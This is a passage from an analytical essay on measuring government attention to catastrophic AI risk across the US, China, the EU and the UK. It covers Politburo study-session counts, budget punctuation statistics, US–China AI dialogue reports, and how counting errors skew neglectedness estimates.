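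None of these is a share for catastrophic risk. The April 2025 session belongs under "possibly catastrophic," so China's share is zero out of 25 on the low count and one out of 25, or 4 percent, on the high count. With so few sessions, a count of zero is still consistent with an underlying share of up to 14 percent.

### How wide is the category?

According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), the current Politburo had devoted roughly a quarter of its study sessions to technology by February 2026, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023. A report could accurately give either 25 percent for technology or 4 percent for AI, and a careless reader might compare the technology figure with an American figure for AI alone.

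Individual sessions can also be hard to classify. The January 2026 session was about future industries, which include embodied AI, and the lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, came from CAICT, the think tank that has studied AI risk for the industry ministry. Counting it as an AI session would double China's share to 8 percent. Researchers who count it should also count American advanced-technology orders that deal partly with AI.

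A Chinese record with more items would give a more precise estimate. *Policy Agenda and Trajectory of the Xi Jinping Administration* (Lim, Ito and Zhang, 2023) analyzed 9,016 articles, roughly 900 a year, from a database of Xi's speeches and activities between November 2012 and October 2022. If 45 of them had been about AI, the share would be 0.5 percent, and the interval would be only about 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

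The larger record has drawbacks. It includes ceremonial telegrams and field visits as well as policy speeches. Its most prominent topic was China's relations with developing countries, perhaps partly because Xi's diplomatic duties produce so many texts. State media also chose which texts to publish. Lim and colleagues think this is unlikely to distort the record of Xi's priorities much, because the Party has to communicate them to about 90 million members.

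Lim and colleagues sorted the articles with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often appear together. Researchers must choose the number of topics in advance and interpret them afterward. The study identified about 25 agendas, far too few to separate catastrophic AI risk from other technology policy. A researcher studying that risk could use the same database but code the AI passages by hand.

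### Choosing the time window

The Politburo's two AI sessions were in October 2018 and April 2025. Anyone comparing single years would find no AI sessions from 2019 through 2024, then 20 percent of sessions on AI in 2025.

Gaps like this are what one would expect for a rare topic. If each session had a 4 percent chance of being about AI and the Politburo held six a year, 78 percent of years would have none:

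0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78

Even over five years, or 30 sessions, there would be a 29 percent chance of none. Percentages also depend on how many sessions were held. One AI session would have been 11 percent of the Politburo's nine sessions in 2023 and 20 percent of its five in 2025.

A Politburo's five-year term is a more sensible window for study sessions. The previous Politburo held 41 between 2017 and 2022, of which one, or 2.4 percent, was on AI. The share has risen to 4.0 percent under the current Politburo, but this is very weak evidence of greater attention because the interval for the earlier share runs from 0.1 to 13 percent.

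Long windows hide recent changes, a serious problem for a subject that moves as fast as AI. The current Politburo first met a month before ChatGPT's release, and averaging that session with those of 2026 treats two very different periods as one. To show those changes, researchers can publish a dated list of the main statements alongside a pooled share for the whole term. They should use the same start and end dates for every country and avoid windows of a few months, because an election or a summer recess can leave them with no records.

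Another option is to measure how long each government took to react to the same event. The Politburo first mentioned artificial general intelligence five months after the release of ChatGPT, and von der Leyen endorsed the warning about extinction after nine and a half months. Because the Politburo's phrase was brief and ambiguous and von der Leyen's wasn't, researchers would have to decide beforehand how explicit a reaction must be to count.

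### Why attention jumps

It is normal in politics for an issue to get about the same small amount of attention year after year and then suddenly get a great deal. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in their 1993 book on American policy and called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

They and later researchers give two main reasons. First, officials with limited attention tend to repeat old decisions and overlook signs that a problem is changing, then overreact when they notice. Second, democratic institutions create friction, because opponents of a change can use committees, courts or vetoes to block it. Pressure for the change builds until it overcomes this friction.

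Researchers usually test for the pattern with yearly percentage changes in budget shares, so a rise in education from 10 to 12 percent of the budget counts as +20 percent. The real figures include more tiny changes and more enormous ones than the roughly bell-shaped distribution that would result if governments adjusted spending smoothly.

Kurtosis is a measure of this shape. The ordinary version is very sensitive to a few extreme values, so budget researchers often prefer L-kurtosis, which uses ranked values. To see how it works, draw four changes at random and rank them from x₁, the lowest, to x₄, the highest. Then draw another two, y and z, to measure the typical spread. With E meaning the average over many draws:

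L-kurtosis = E[(x₄ − x₁) − 3(x₃ − x₂)] / (2 × E|y − z|)

The result is large when most changes are tiny and a few are huge, because the two middle values are then close together while the outer ones can be far apart. It is 0.123 for a bell curve, and values near 1 indicate extreme jumps.

### Bigger jumps in Chinese provinces

Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, found larger jumps in China than in democracies. If friction were the only cause, jumps should be smaller in one-party states, because nobody can openly block what the leaders want. They used official spending figures for 1995–2012, divided into 28 categories such as education and agriculture. They describe their sample as 28 regions, but their table lists 27, the number of provinces and autonomous regions in mainland China. They left out Beijing, Shanghai and the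 other two cities that the central government runs directly.

The table shows their average for the Chinese regions beside the figures they collected from earlier studies.

| Budget | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Danish local governments | 0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 |
| US states | 0.40 |
| Hong Kong, 1985–2007 | 0.49 |
| United States, national | 0.54 |
| Hong Kong, 1946–85 | 0.71 |
| Chinese regions, average | 0.87 |

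Even the lowest Chinese score, 0.66 for Guangdong, was above the American one. Jiangxi, Shaanxi and Tibet each scored 0.99.

Chan and Zhao attribute the difference to poor information. Local officials have reasons to tell their superiors that current policy is working, and the state restricts the journalists, opposition parties and campaigners who might contradict them. Leaders therefore miss new problems until these threaten the government's survival. They then make drastic changes, which nobody can moderate.

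To test this, they ranked the regions by labor disputes per person, on the theory that officials watch for worker unrest and adjust policy sooner when they see it. Regions with more disputes tended to have smaller jumps (Kendall's correlation was −0.276). Ignoring ties, the region with more disputes had the smaller jumps in about 64 percent of pairs of regions, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

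That relationship is fairly weak and has some exceptions. Tibet had one of the highest rates of disputes but also one of the highest L-kurtosis scores. Guangdong had many disputes and the smallest jumps, but it is also rich and exports a great deal, and either might steady its budget regardless of disputes.

The size of the gap between China and the democracies is also uncertain. Tiny budget categories can produce huge percentage changes, but Chan and Zhao removed these in steps and the Chinese average stayed well above the democratic figures. China's reorganization of its budget categories in 2007, partway through their study period, is a harder problem. They describe the reporting as relatively consistent, but abolishing or redefining a category can look like a dramatic shift in priorities, so some of the jumps may be changes in accounting.

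### Evidence from other governments and other records

Hong Kong and Hungary both fit the information explanation. Hong Kong's L-kurtosis fell from 0.71 to 0.49 after it began introducing elected institutions in the 1980s. In *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy*, Sebők and Berki (2018) examined 2,580 observations of Hungarian spending categories between 1868 and 2013 and found lower kurtosis under democracy than under other regimes. Comparing a country with its own past is useful because much of its geography and culture stays the same, though Hungary's economy and borders changed enormously over those years.

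Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, took a similar approach with countries including Brazil, Turkey and Russia. They reasoned that authoritarian rule has opposing effects, since fewer institutions can block change but leaders have less reason to listen to civil society. Brazilian budgets combined stability and jumps under every regime, but the size of the jumps differed.

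Long quiet periods and sudden jumps are therefore common to both kinds of system. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes* (Sebők, Balázs and Molnár, 2022) found the same pattern in 73 years of Hungarian policy agendas, including the socialist period. American hearings on AI jumped in much the same way in 2023, so a sudden burst of Chinese documents on AI after years of near silence isn't peculiar to one-party rule.

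Research on China's leaders is harder to reconcile with an explanation based only on information. *Elite bargains and policy priorities in authoritarian regimes* (Chan, Lam and Chen, 2021) found that priorities changed more often under Xi than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, and covered a narrower range of subjects, especially in bodies close to Xi's direct control. Many scholars think Xi has made the Party more repressive and less responsive to the public, so if poor information were the full explanation, one would expect longer periods of inertia under him. Chan and colleagues point to leadership style instead. Hu bargained with other members of the elite, which let officials protect their own policy areas, while Xi can order them to change direction.

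Chen and Thomson also found that large changes in China's plans and laws often came with a change of leader, and that the agenda became more diverse over seven decades. That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of a narrower focus under Xi, since diversity could have dipped recently despite the long-term rise.

The level of government also matters. Yang and Zhou found that the central government's attention, measured by its executive meetings, was less stable than that of the provinces. Chan and Zhao's figure of 0.87 comes from regional budgets, so it does not estimate how abruptly the Politburo's attention to AI changes.

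If two governments give an issue such as AI risk the same attention on average but one does so in larger bursts, that government will look less interested in most years and far more interested in a few. Researchers should therefore be especially wary of comparing a single year in China with a single year elsewhere. They should also avoid averaging across a change of leader, which means starting a new averaging period if China's leadership changes at the next Party congress, due in 2027.

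### Levels, changes or ranks

Comparing levels means saying that AI has a larger share of one government's agenda than of another's. This requires records with the same function, one coding rule, the same dates, and enough items from each government to give intervals narrow enough to be useful. Congressional hearings and British select committee inquiries come closest to meeting these requirements. A hearing usually lasts a few hours while an inquiry can take months, so researchers should count each of the inquiry's public evidence sessions separately. There are too few study sessions to compare levels with any other record.

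When the records differ in kind but each is consistent over time, comparing changes within each record is better than comparing levels across them. A researcher could say that AI's share of European Council conclusions rose between two periods while its share of presidential orders fell, without claiming that 3 percent means the same in both. Growth rates are misleading when counts are small (a rise from one statement to three is a tripling), so the raw counts should appear beside them.

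Topic shares fluctuate more in some records than in others, so it also helps to compare the change in AI's share with the changes for other topics in the same record. A tripling of AI's share in one year is remarkable if only one topic in 50 rose that much, but not if a third of all topics did.

Ranks are useful when even the size of a change is hard to interpret. A researcher can rank the topics within each record and report, for example, that AI is third among 25 in one country and twelfth in another. Both countries need the same list of topics, because splitting "technology" into five parts would push each part down the ranking. Ranks also fail when most topics tie. The current Politburo, for example, has held one study session on AI and one each on employment, trade rules, religion and natural disasters.

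Researchers can rank governments without a common scale if comparisons of several types of record give the same order. If AI catastrophic risk makes up a clearly larger share of leaders' statements, of technical guidance and of committee work in Britain than in the United States, Britain ranks higher however the records are weighted. If the comparisons disagree, the order depends on the weights, and researchers should publish the separate results. China has no good match for the legislative records, so any ranking that includes it has to rely on the other types.

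## Checking whether the words reflect real priority

Attention shares measure how much of an agenda AI risk takes up, but not whether a government would sacrifice anything to reduce that risk. Finding the same message in more documents is weak evidence of priority, because officials often copy each other's wording. More useful checks are whether anyone acted on the words, what they gave up to do so, and whether leaders tell their own officials what they tell foreigners.

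### Following a phrase down the hierarchy

Researchers can look for a distinctive phrase from a leader's speech in lower-level documents, then check whether any rules, staff or money are attached to it. In April 2025 Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and the Five-Year Plan later repeated the call. The repetition shows that officials took note of the instruction, but not that China has an early-warning system.

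There are some signs of action. Five months after the speech, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on AI emergency response, though they don't explicitly cover the most advanced risks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a new Chinese working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The group takes up experts' time, which makes it better evidence of priority than a slogan, but it has no power to give companies orders. Spending is the hardest to trace because published Chinese budgets seldom list anything as narrow as AI early warning.

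It may also be too soon to expect binding rules. Chinese regulators cited Xi's October 2019 speech on blockchain in guidance issued 20 months later. With the same delay, guidance citing the April 2025 speech would come out in December 2026.

Some actions came before the speech, so it can't explain them. China's AI safety association, for example, dates from February 2025, two months before Xi spoke. Researchers should look for earlier drafts and announcements before crediting a speech with a result.

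In the same speech, Xi also called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, which provides a useful comparison. If that call led to subsidies and construction while the warning about risk led only to guidelines, the difference would be some evidence of his officials' priorities, even if nobody knew how large either budget should have been.

### What provincial echoes are worth

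Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to endorse the April 2025 speech within about a week. Such public declarations of loyalty to a leader's instructions are known as *biaotai* (表态). Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to build a new computing power system and speed up the "AI+" program. The quoted pledge includes nothing about early warning or emergencies. This suggests that Wang most wanted to be seen supporting the part of the speech about developing AI, though one quotation can't show that Zhejiang ignored safety.

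These meetings are weak evidence because officials would probably hold them whatever the subject. Suppose provinces hold meetings after 95 percent of speeches on subjects the leadership cares about deeply, and after 90 percent of speeches on other subjects. An analyst who starts with a 50 percent estimate that the leadership cares deeply should raise it only to 51 percent after seeing a meeting:

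0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Now suppose provinces create a new budget line after 40 percent of speeches on subjects the leadership cares about deeply, but after only 10 percent of speeches on other subjects. A new budget line would then raise the same analyst's estimate to 80 percent.

A provincial document deserves more weight if it names an office, a deadline or a sum of money, and more again if the office still exists a year later. Researchers should record provincial documents that only echo a speech as follow-ups to that speech, just as they would national debates about an EU summit.

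### Looking for costly action

A government can show that it takes a risk seriously by spending money, such as on a testing institute, or by making a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as passing a law. The political scientist James Fearon described both kinds of signal in a 1997 article on foreign policy. The table compares the four systems, counting only actions relevant to catastrophic risk.

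| System | Government testing of advanced models | Binding duties on developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Commerce Department center and the national laboratories | None in federal statute | An export order restricting one model in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | None | Nothing to enforce |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the Commission | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Power to fine developers from August 2026 |
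| China | State-backed laboratories, with no single body in charge | Mostly on content, not catastrophe | Mostly of content rules |

In the United States, years of hearings have not led to a federal law on frontier models. That doesn't prove members of Congress were insincere, since a bill can fail in either chamber or be vetoed. State legislatures have acted, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

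The White House can act without those votes, so its choices are better evidence of its priorities. Those choices have been mixed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, as the government's largest pool of expertise in evaluating frontier models. Five companies have agreed to let it test their models, but the agreements are voluntary. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out a new executive order.

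Another part of the government has done more with less publicity. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A count of speeches would miss this sustained, skilled work on a catastrophic risk. In 2026, the Commerce Department also used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might get around its safeguards. The order was binding and costly, although rivalry with other countries was evidently part of the motive.

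The EU has gone furthest on binding duties. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could start fining them only in August 2026, so a lack of fines by December would be weak evidence of low priority. Britain has spent money without passing a law. The government promised £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, but it still can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

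According to Asia Society, China has no law on catastrophic AI risk and no body with clear authority to evaluate it. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025, found that the country's AI safety association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Some of its members do have resources. Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published test results for Chinese and foreign models, using software from the British institute.

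Chinese regulators can impose binding rules much faster than Congress can, as their rules on deepfakes showed. A lack of such rules on catastrophic risk is therefore stronger evidence of low priority in Beijing than in Washington. But Sheehan offers another explanation on the ChinaTalk podcast. He says the Party tends to control a new technology's political effects first, then use it for growth, and only later deal with its wider effects. He thinks China is only beginning that last phase with AI.

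A comparison of governments should leave out companies' own testing, because counting it would give the US government credit for regulating AI companies lightly. Sheehan says that American companies test for frontier risks far more than Chinese companies do, partly because they have faced so little regulation. Chinese companies already have to meet many government requirements and add little voluntary testing.

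### Three accounts of one meeting

Leaders have reasons to sound responsible in front of foreigners, so one check is to compare what they say abroad with what they tell their own officials. The meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, shows how much accounts of a single conversation can differ.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint" and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

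China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't report that Trump agreed, and it doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a military agreement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview, one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI and another in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first wording would cover an AI system that picks targets for a single drone, while the second might not. According to Voice of America, no written statement released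 after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Researchers should record each of these as a statement by the person who made it, and call something an agreement only if both governments' accounts contain it. By that rule, Bessent's remarks are evidence of American, but not Chinese, attention to autonomous weapons.

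In July, four months before Shenzhen, Xi urged the Politburo to expand the military's use of unmanned and intelligent technology, and Xinhua's summary contained nothing about the dangers. His request doesn't contradict the agreement Bessent described, because a military can use more AI and still keep people in charge of it. A published order to Chinese or American commanders restricting autonomous weapons would be much better evidence than either leader's remarks.

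### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The 2026 dialogue on AI began with a similar mismatch. China announced it as a formal outcome of the May summit in Beijing, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society published its roadmap. China's commerce ministry said the two governments first discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

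Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." The Chinese list says "AI," so a keyword search could easily record the one dialogue as two.

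Bessent gave more detail on the American plan on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't identify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 24, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

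The known results are therefore limited to one discussion within trade talks and an alert channel that both sides have agreed to but not publicly explained. Such arrangements can be fragile. The two governments held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of participants, who were generalist diplomats and White House staff without technical expertise or authority over frontier models.

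*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, gives a more detailed agenda for the November talks than the official list. It cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the two sides would first discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control. They would then work out which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a government failed to report one. This is useful evidence because the text was written in Chinese for a domestic audience, though foreign diplomats and journalists also read the account.

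### Is China's concern sincere?

Some analysts see growing concern among Chinese officials. Sheehan said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, although officials hadn't decided what they thought about it. He based this partly on changes between the first two versions of TC260's framework and on conversations with people involved. Stronger statements followed, including Xi's mention of loss of control in July and a regulator's warning about "extreme" loss-of-control risks in September. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leading AI safety researcher joking that Xi's July remarks "could have been written by me." The obvious objection is that nearly all of this is talk, and that officials can put a danger on the agenda without ranking it above anything else.

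Others think the agenda is mainly about development, despite the safety language. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, was told by contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. AI-assisted weapons received little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking it up. AI Frontiers similarly concludes that frontier safety comes second to development and economic growth.

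Graylin's evidence comes from unnamed contacts, and laboratories' priorities may differ from officials'. He also predicted that China was unlikely to be receptive to proposals about loss of control, but within about three months the account linked to the state broadcaster was describing talks with Washington on that subject. The Chinese government could put development first, as the American government does, and still treat catastrophic risk as a real priority.

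On the third view, Chinese leaders talk about AI safety mainly to look responsible abroad. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" on AI safety, then changed course after realizing that the world expected both powers to lead and that taking part had little downside. The AI safety association also fits this view. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans," but the association had no Chinese-language website in 2025.

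Diplomatic advantage may explain why Chinese leaders repeat the message so often abroad, but not why officials also write it into guidance for Chinese companies. Xi gave his April 2025 warning to the Politburo, and TC260 released its most explicit texts at a domestic event, mainly for Chinese ministries and developers. Sheehan's impression in May was also that the Americans, not the Chinese, were pushing to discuss AI safety at the summit.

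Part of the disagreement is about which dangers worry the Party. Sheehan suggests that Chinese officials have been more skeptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make weapons because they feel less threatened by foreign terrorist groups. Gewirtz disagrees, saying that the Party under Xi plans for worst cases more than any other government he can think of, and that its officials are skeptical because they have assumed AI adds little to existing capabilities. If he is right, their views could change quickly after a convincing demonstration that AI adds more.

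The evidence best fits the view that officials have begun to take catastrophic risk seriously but still rank it well below growth and political control. Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, or a properly staffed body to run them, would be good reason to think they give it a higher priority. If safety language disappeared from domestic documents after talks with Washington broke down, the diplomatic explanation would be much more plausible.

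### The same suspicion for democracies

Politicians in democracies also gain from statements that take little effort or risk. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described "position taking," in which members of Congress win credit with voters for stating a popular view, whether or not anything comes of it. If a senator introduces a bill to ban superintelligence a few weeks before an election, the bill alone can't show whether the senator is sincere. Months of negotiation with the other party, or a vote that angers donors or the senator's own party leaders, would be better evidence.

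The Trump administration has also changed its words faster than its policies. Gewirtz says Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety until Anthropic began briefing them on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. The administration then took the danger more seriously. Because the change followed new evidence, it was probably more than public relations. But the June executive order left testing voluntary, and in September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

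European governments deserve the same scrutiny. EU institutions adopted costly rules in 2024 and spent much of 2026 delaying some of them, though the delayed duties mostly concerned ordinary harms. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI bill. This order may be sensible because companies can move, but it also lets ministers call for strict rules abroad while postponing a conflict with the industry at home.

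## How measurement errors distort global neglectedness estimates

Someone who uses attention figures to decide where more work would do the most good has to turn them into an estimate of neglectedness. An error in counting attention then leads to an error in the estimated value of an additional grant or researcher.

### The formula

People working on a problem usually take the best opportunities first, so each extra person or dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. This means that each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, so going from 100 to 200 researchers achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

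If B is the total benefit, R is the amount of resources already present, and k is a constant that depends on the problem:

B = k × ln R

value of one more unit = dB/dR = k / R

The value of an additional unit is therefore inversely proportional to the amount already there. If a problem has 2,000 researchers and a funder thinks it has 1,000, the funder will overestimate the value of adding another researcher by a factor of two.

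In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might follow this curve. Suppose a field has many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. About as many take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000, and the harder ones aren't more useful on average. Solving the second group then takes about ten times as much work as solving the first but brings roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the model could also apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

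Under the formula, an extra unit of work is worth a fifth as much when a field has 1,000 units as when it has 200. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which people worked on 100 problems at once without knowing which were easy, and the value fell to about a quarter. The formula is an approximation and can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents some evidence for the formula, drawn from data on drug approvals, quality of life and the history of research, among other things. Politics is probably less regular, because a law either passes or fails. If every member of the US House votes, a bill needs 218 supporters, and the 218th makes far more difference than the tenth. Extra attention might accomplish little in a legislature that pays the issue hardly any, so the formula is better for rough comparisons than for predicting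 the effect of one more hearing.

80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), an early set of research notes, argues that if you care about an outcome K times as much as society does, you should expect working on it to be about K times as effective as other investments, by your own values. It extends this argument to politicians who invest attention and political capital in causes. The argument applies best to opportunities that society is almost willing to take up, such as a regulation that nearly has enough support.

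When attention stands in for resources, the error in neglectedness is a simple ratio:

estimated neglectedness / true neglectedness = true attention / measured attention

The formula fails if measured attention is zero, because the next unit would then have infinite value. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. Researchers need a similar rule for governments, since a count of zero often means only that nobody found the right document.

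### Which way each error pushes

| Error | Measured attention | Estimated neglectedness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring missing Chinese or EU records as zero or nearly zero | Too low | Too high |
| Treating leaders' unpublished discussions as if they never took place | Too low | Too high |
| Counting every use of *anquan* as AI safety | Too high | Too low |
| Counting every mention of AI as attention to catastrophic risk | Too high | Too low |
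| Relying on English-language newsletters that select safety news | Too high | Too low |
| Counting talk in open legislatures as if it were a decision | Too high | Too low |
| Counting dismissive remarks as work on the problem | Too high | Too low |

Measurement errors involving Chinese sources can make estimates of political attention too low or too high, so a Chinese figure can't be corrected without knowing how it was produced. The AI Index's limit of one mention a year is far too low for China, while a search for *anquan* would overcount by including notices about cybersecurity and censorship.

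Counting all mentions of AI also breaks one of 80,000 Hours' rules, which is to define a problem the same way when judging its size and its neglectedness. Someone who measures size by the deaths an AI catastrophe could cause, but attention by speeches about AI in schools, is measuring two different problems.

Editors of newsletters about Chinese AI safety find documents that most foreign readers would miss, but they choose what is relevant to their readers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, for example, profiles three prominent scientists whom it describes as "among the most vocal on safety issues." That is a sensible choice for a newsletter, but a reader who took the three as typical would overestimate how much Chinese scientists worry about AI.

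A newsletter about AI safety can make a government seem to pay more attention to the subject than it does. Suppose an editor reads 1,000 Chinese policy documents in a month and writes about the 20 that concern AI safety. Every document in the newsletter is about safety, but only 2 percent of the documents the editor read are. Researchers can use newsletters to find documents, but they need the full set to calculate a share.

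Open legislatures are hard to compare with closed ones because they publish much of the discussion that precedes a decision, and often no decision follows. If one government holds 40 public debates before adopting a rule and another publishes only the rule, a simple count records 41 items for the first and 1 for the second. Debates still have some value because they can inform members and build support for a later law. Publishing separate totals for debates and decisions lets a funder decide how much weight to give the debates.

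Dismissive remarks count as political attention, but a senator who calls AI takeover a hoax isn't putting any effort into solving the problem. Neglectedness estimates should therefore include only remarks that affirm the risk. If half of a parliament's speeches on the risk are dismissive, including all of them would cut estimated neglectedness in half.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose AI catastrophic risk takes up 2 percent of each government's agenda, and a researcher gives the United States a weight of 0.45, China 0.35, the EU 0.15 and the United Kingdom 0.05. The true global average is 2 percent.

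Now suppose the researcher has almost no Chinese records and enters China as 0.1 percent:

0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 1.34 percent

The true average is about 1.5 times this figure, so the researcher overstates neglectedness by a factor of about 1.5. If the EU's records are also missing and the researcher enters the EU as zero, the average falls to about 1.04 percent and the overstatement grows to a factor of 1.9.

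A second researcher counts every use of *anquan* and enters China as 6 percent:

0.45 × 2 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.4 percent

This understates neglectedness by a factor of 1.7. The two researchers agree about three of the four governments, but one's global average is about two and a half times the other's.

The result also depends on the order of the calculation. The first researcher averaged the attention shares and then took the reciprocal of the average. Taking each country's reciprocal first and then averaging would overstate neglectedness 7.7 times, because China's tiny share has a huge reciprocal that would dominate the result. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* describes the same problem in estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness, where changing the order can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Averaging first is safer when some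 entries are unreliable.

### What should set the weights?

The other three governments are all at 2 percent in the example, so the size of the error depends only on China's weight. The table repeats the calculation with other weights. The population weights are rounded from real populations, and the rest are invented.

| Basis for the weights | US | China | EU | UK | Neglectedness overstated if China is entered as 0.1% | Neglectedness understated if China is entered as 6% |
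|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Leading developers | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Ability to regulate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Computing power | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Population is the easiest weight to measure but the hardest to defend. It would work well for estimating how many people live under a government that pays attention to the risk. But an AI catastrophe could cross borders, and a government with many citizens isn't necessarily able to prevent one. Population weights would also make it hard to justify leaving out India, which has more people than China.

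Weighting by computing power reflects where companies could train dangerous models. Researchers need to specify whether they assign the weights by the location of the chips or by the nationality of the company using them, since an American company can train a model in a data center abroad. Weighting by leading developers avoids that problem but gives the EU almost no weight, even though it is the only one of the four jurisdictions with binding duties aimed at systemic risk from advanced models.

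Ability to regulate is the best basis for weighting governments in a global estimate of how neglected government work on AI risk is, because attention achieves more when a government can act on it. The United States and China have authority over the companies based there, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. The drawback is that someone has to judge how much weight to give each of these powers. A researcher could weight by ability to regulate for the main estimate and by computing power as a check, and should choose both sets of weights before seeing the attention figures.

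### Which countries do published estimates cover?

The best-known estimates of how neglected AI risk is are counts of the people working on it, and most don't specify which countries they cover. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the number at about 400 "around the world," with a 90 percent interval from 200 to 1,000. He took the geometric mean of three estimates for each type of work. The estimates for technical research were 196, 580 and 267, which gives about 312, and those for governance and strategy were 151, 100 and 81, which gives about 107.

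Hilton doesn't break the total down by country, so a reader can't tell how many of the 400 were in China. He does warn that AI Watch, the database behind one of his estimates, may lack data on some organizations.

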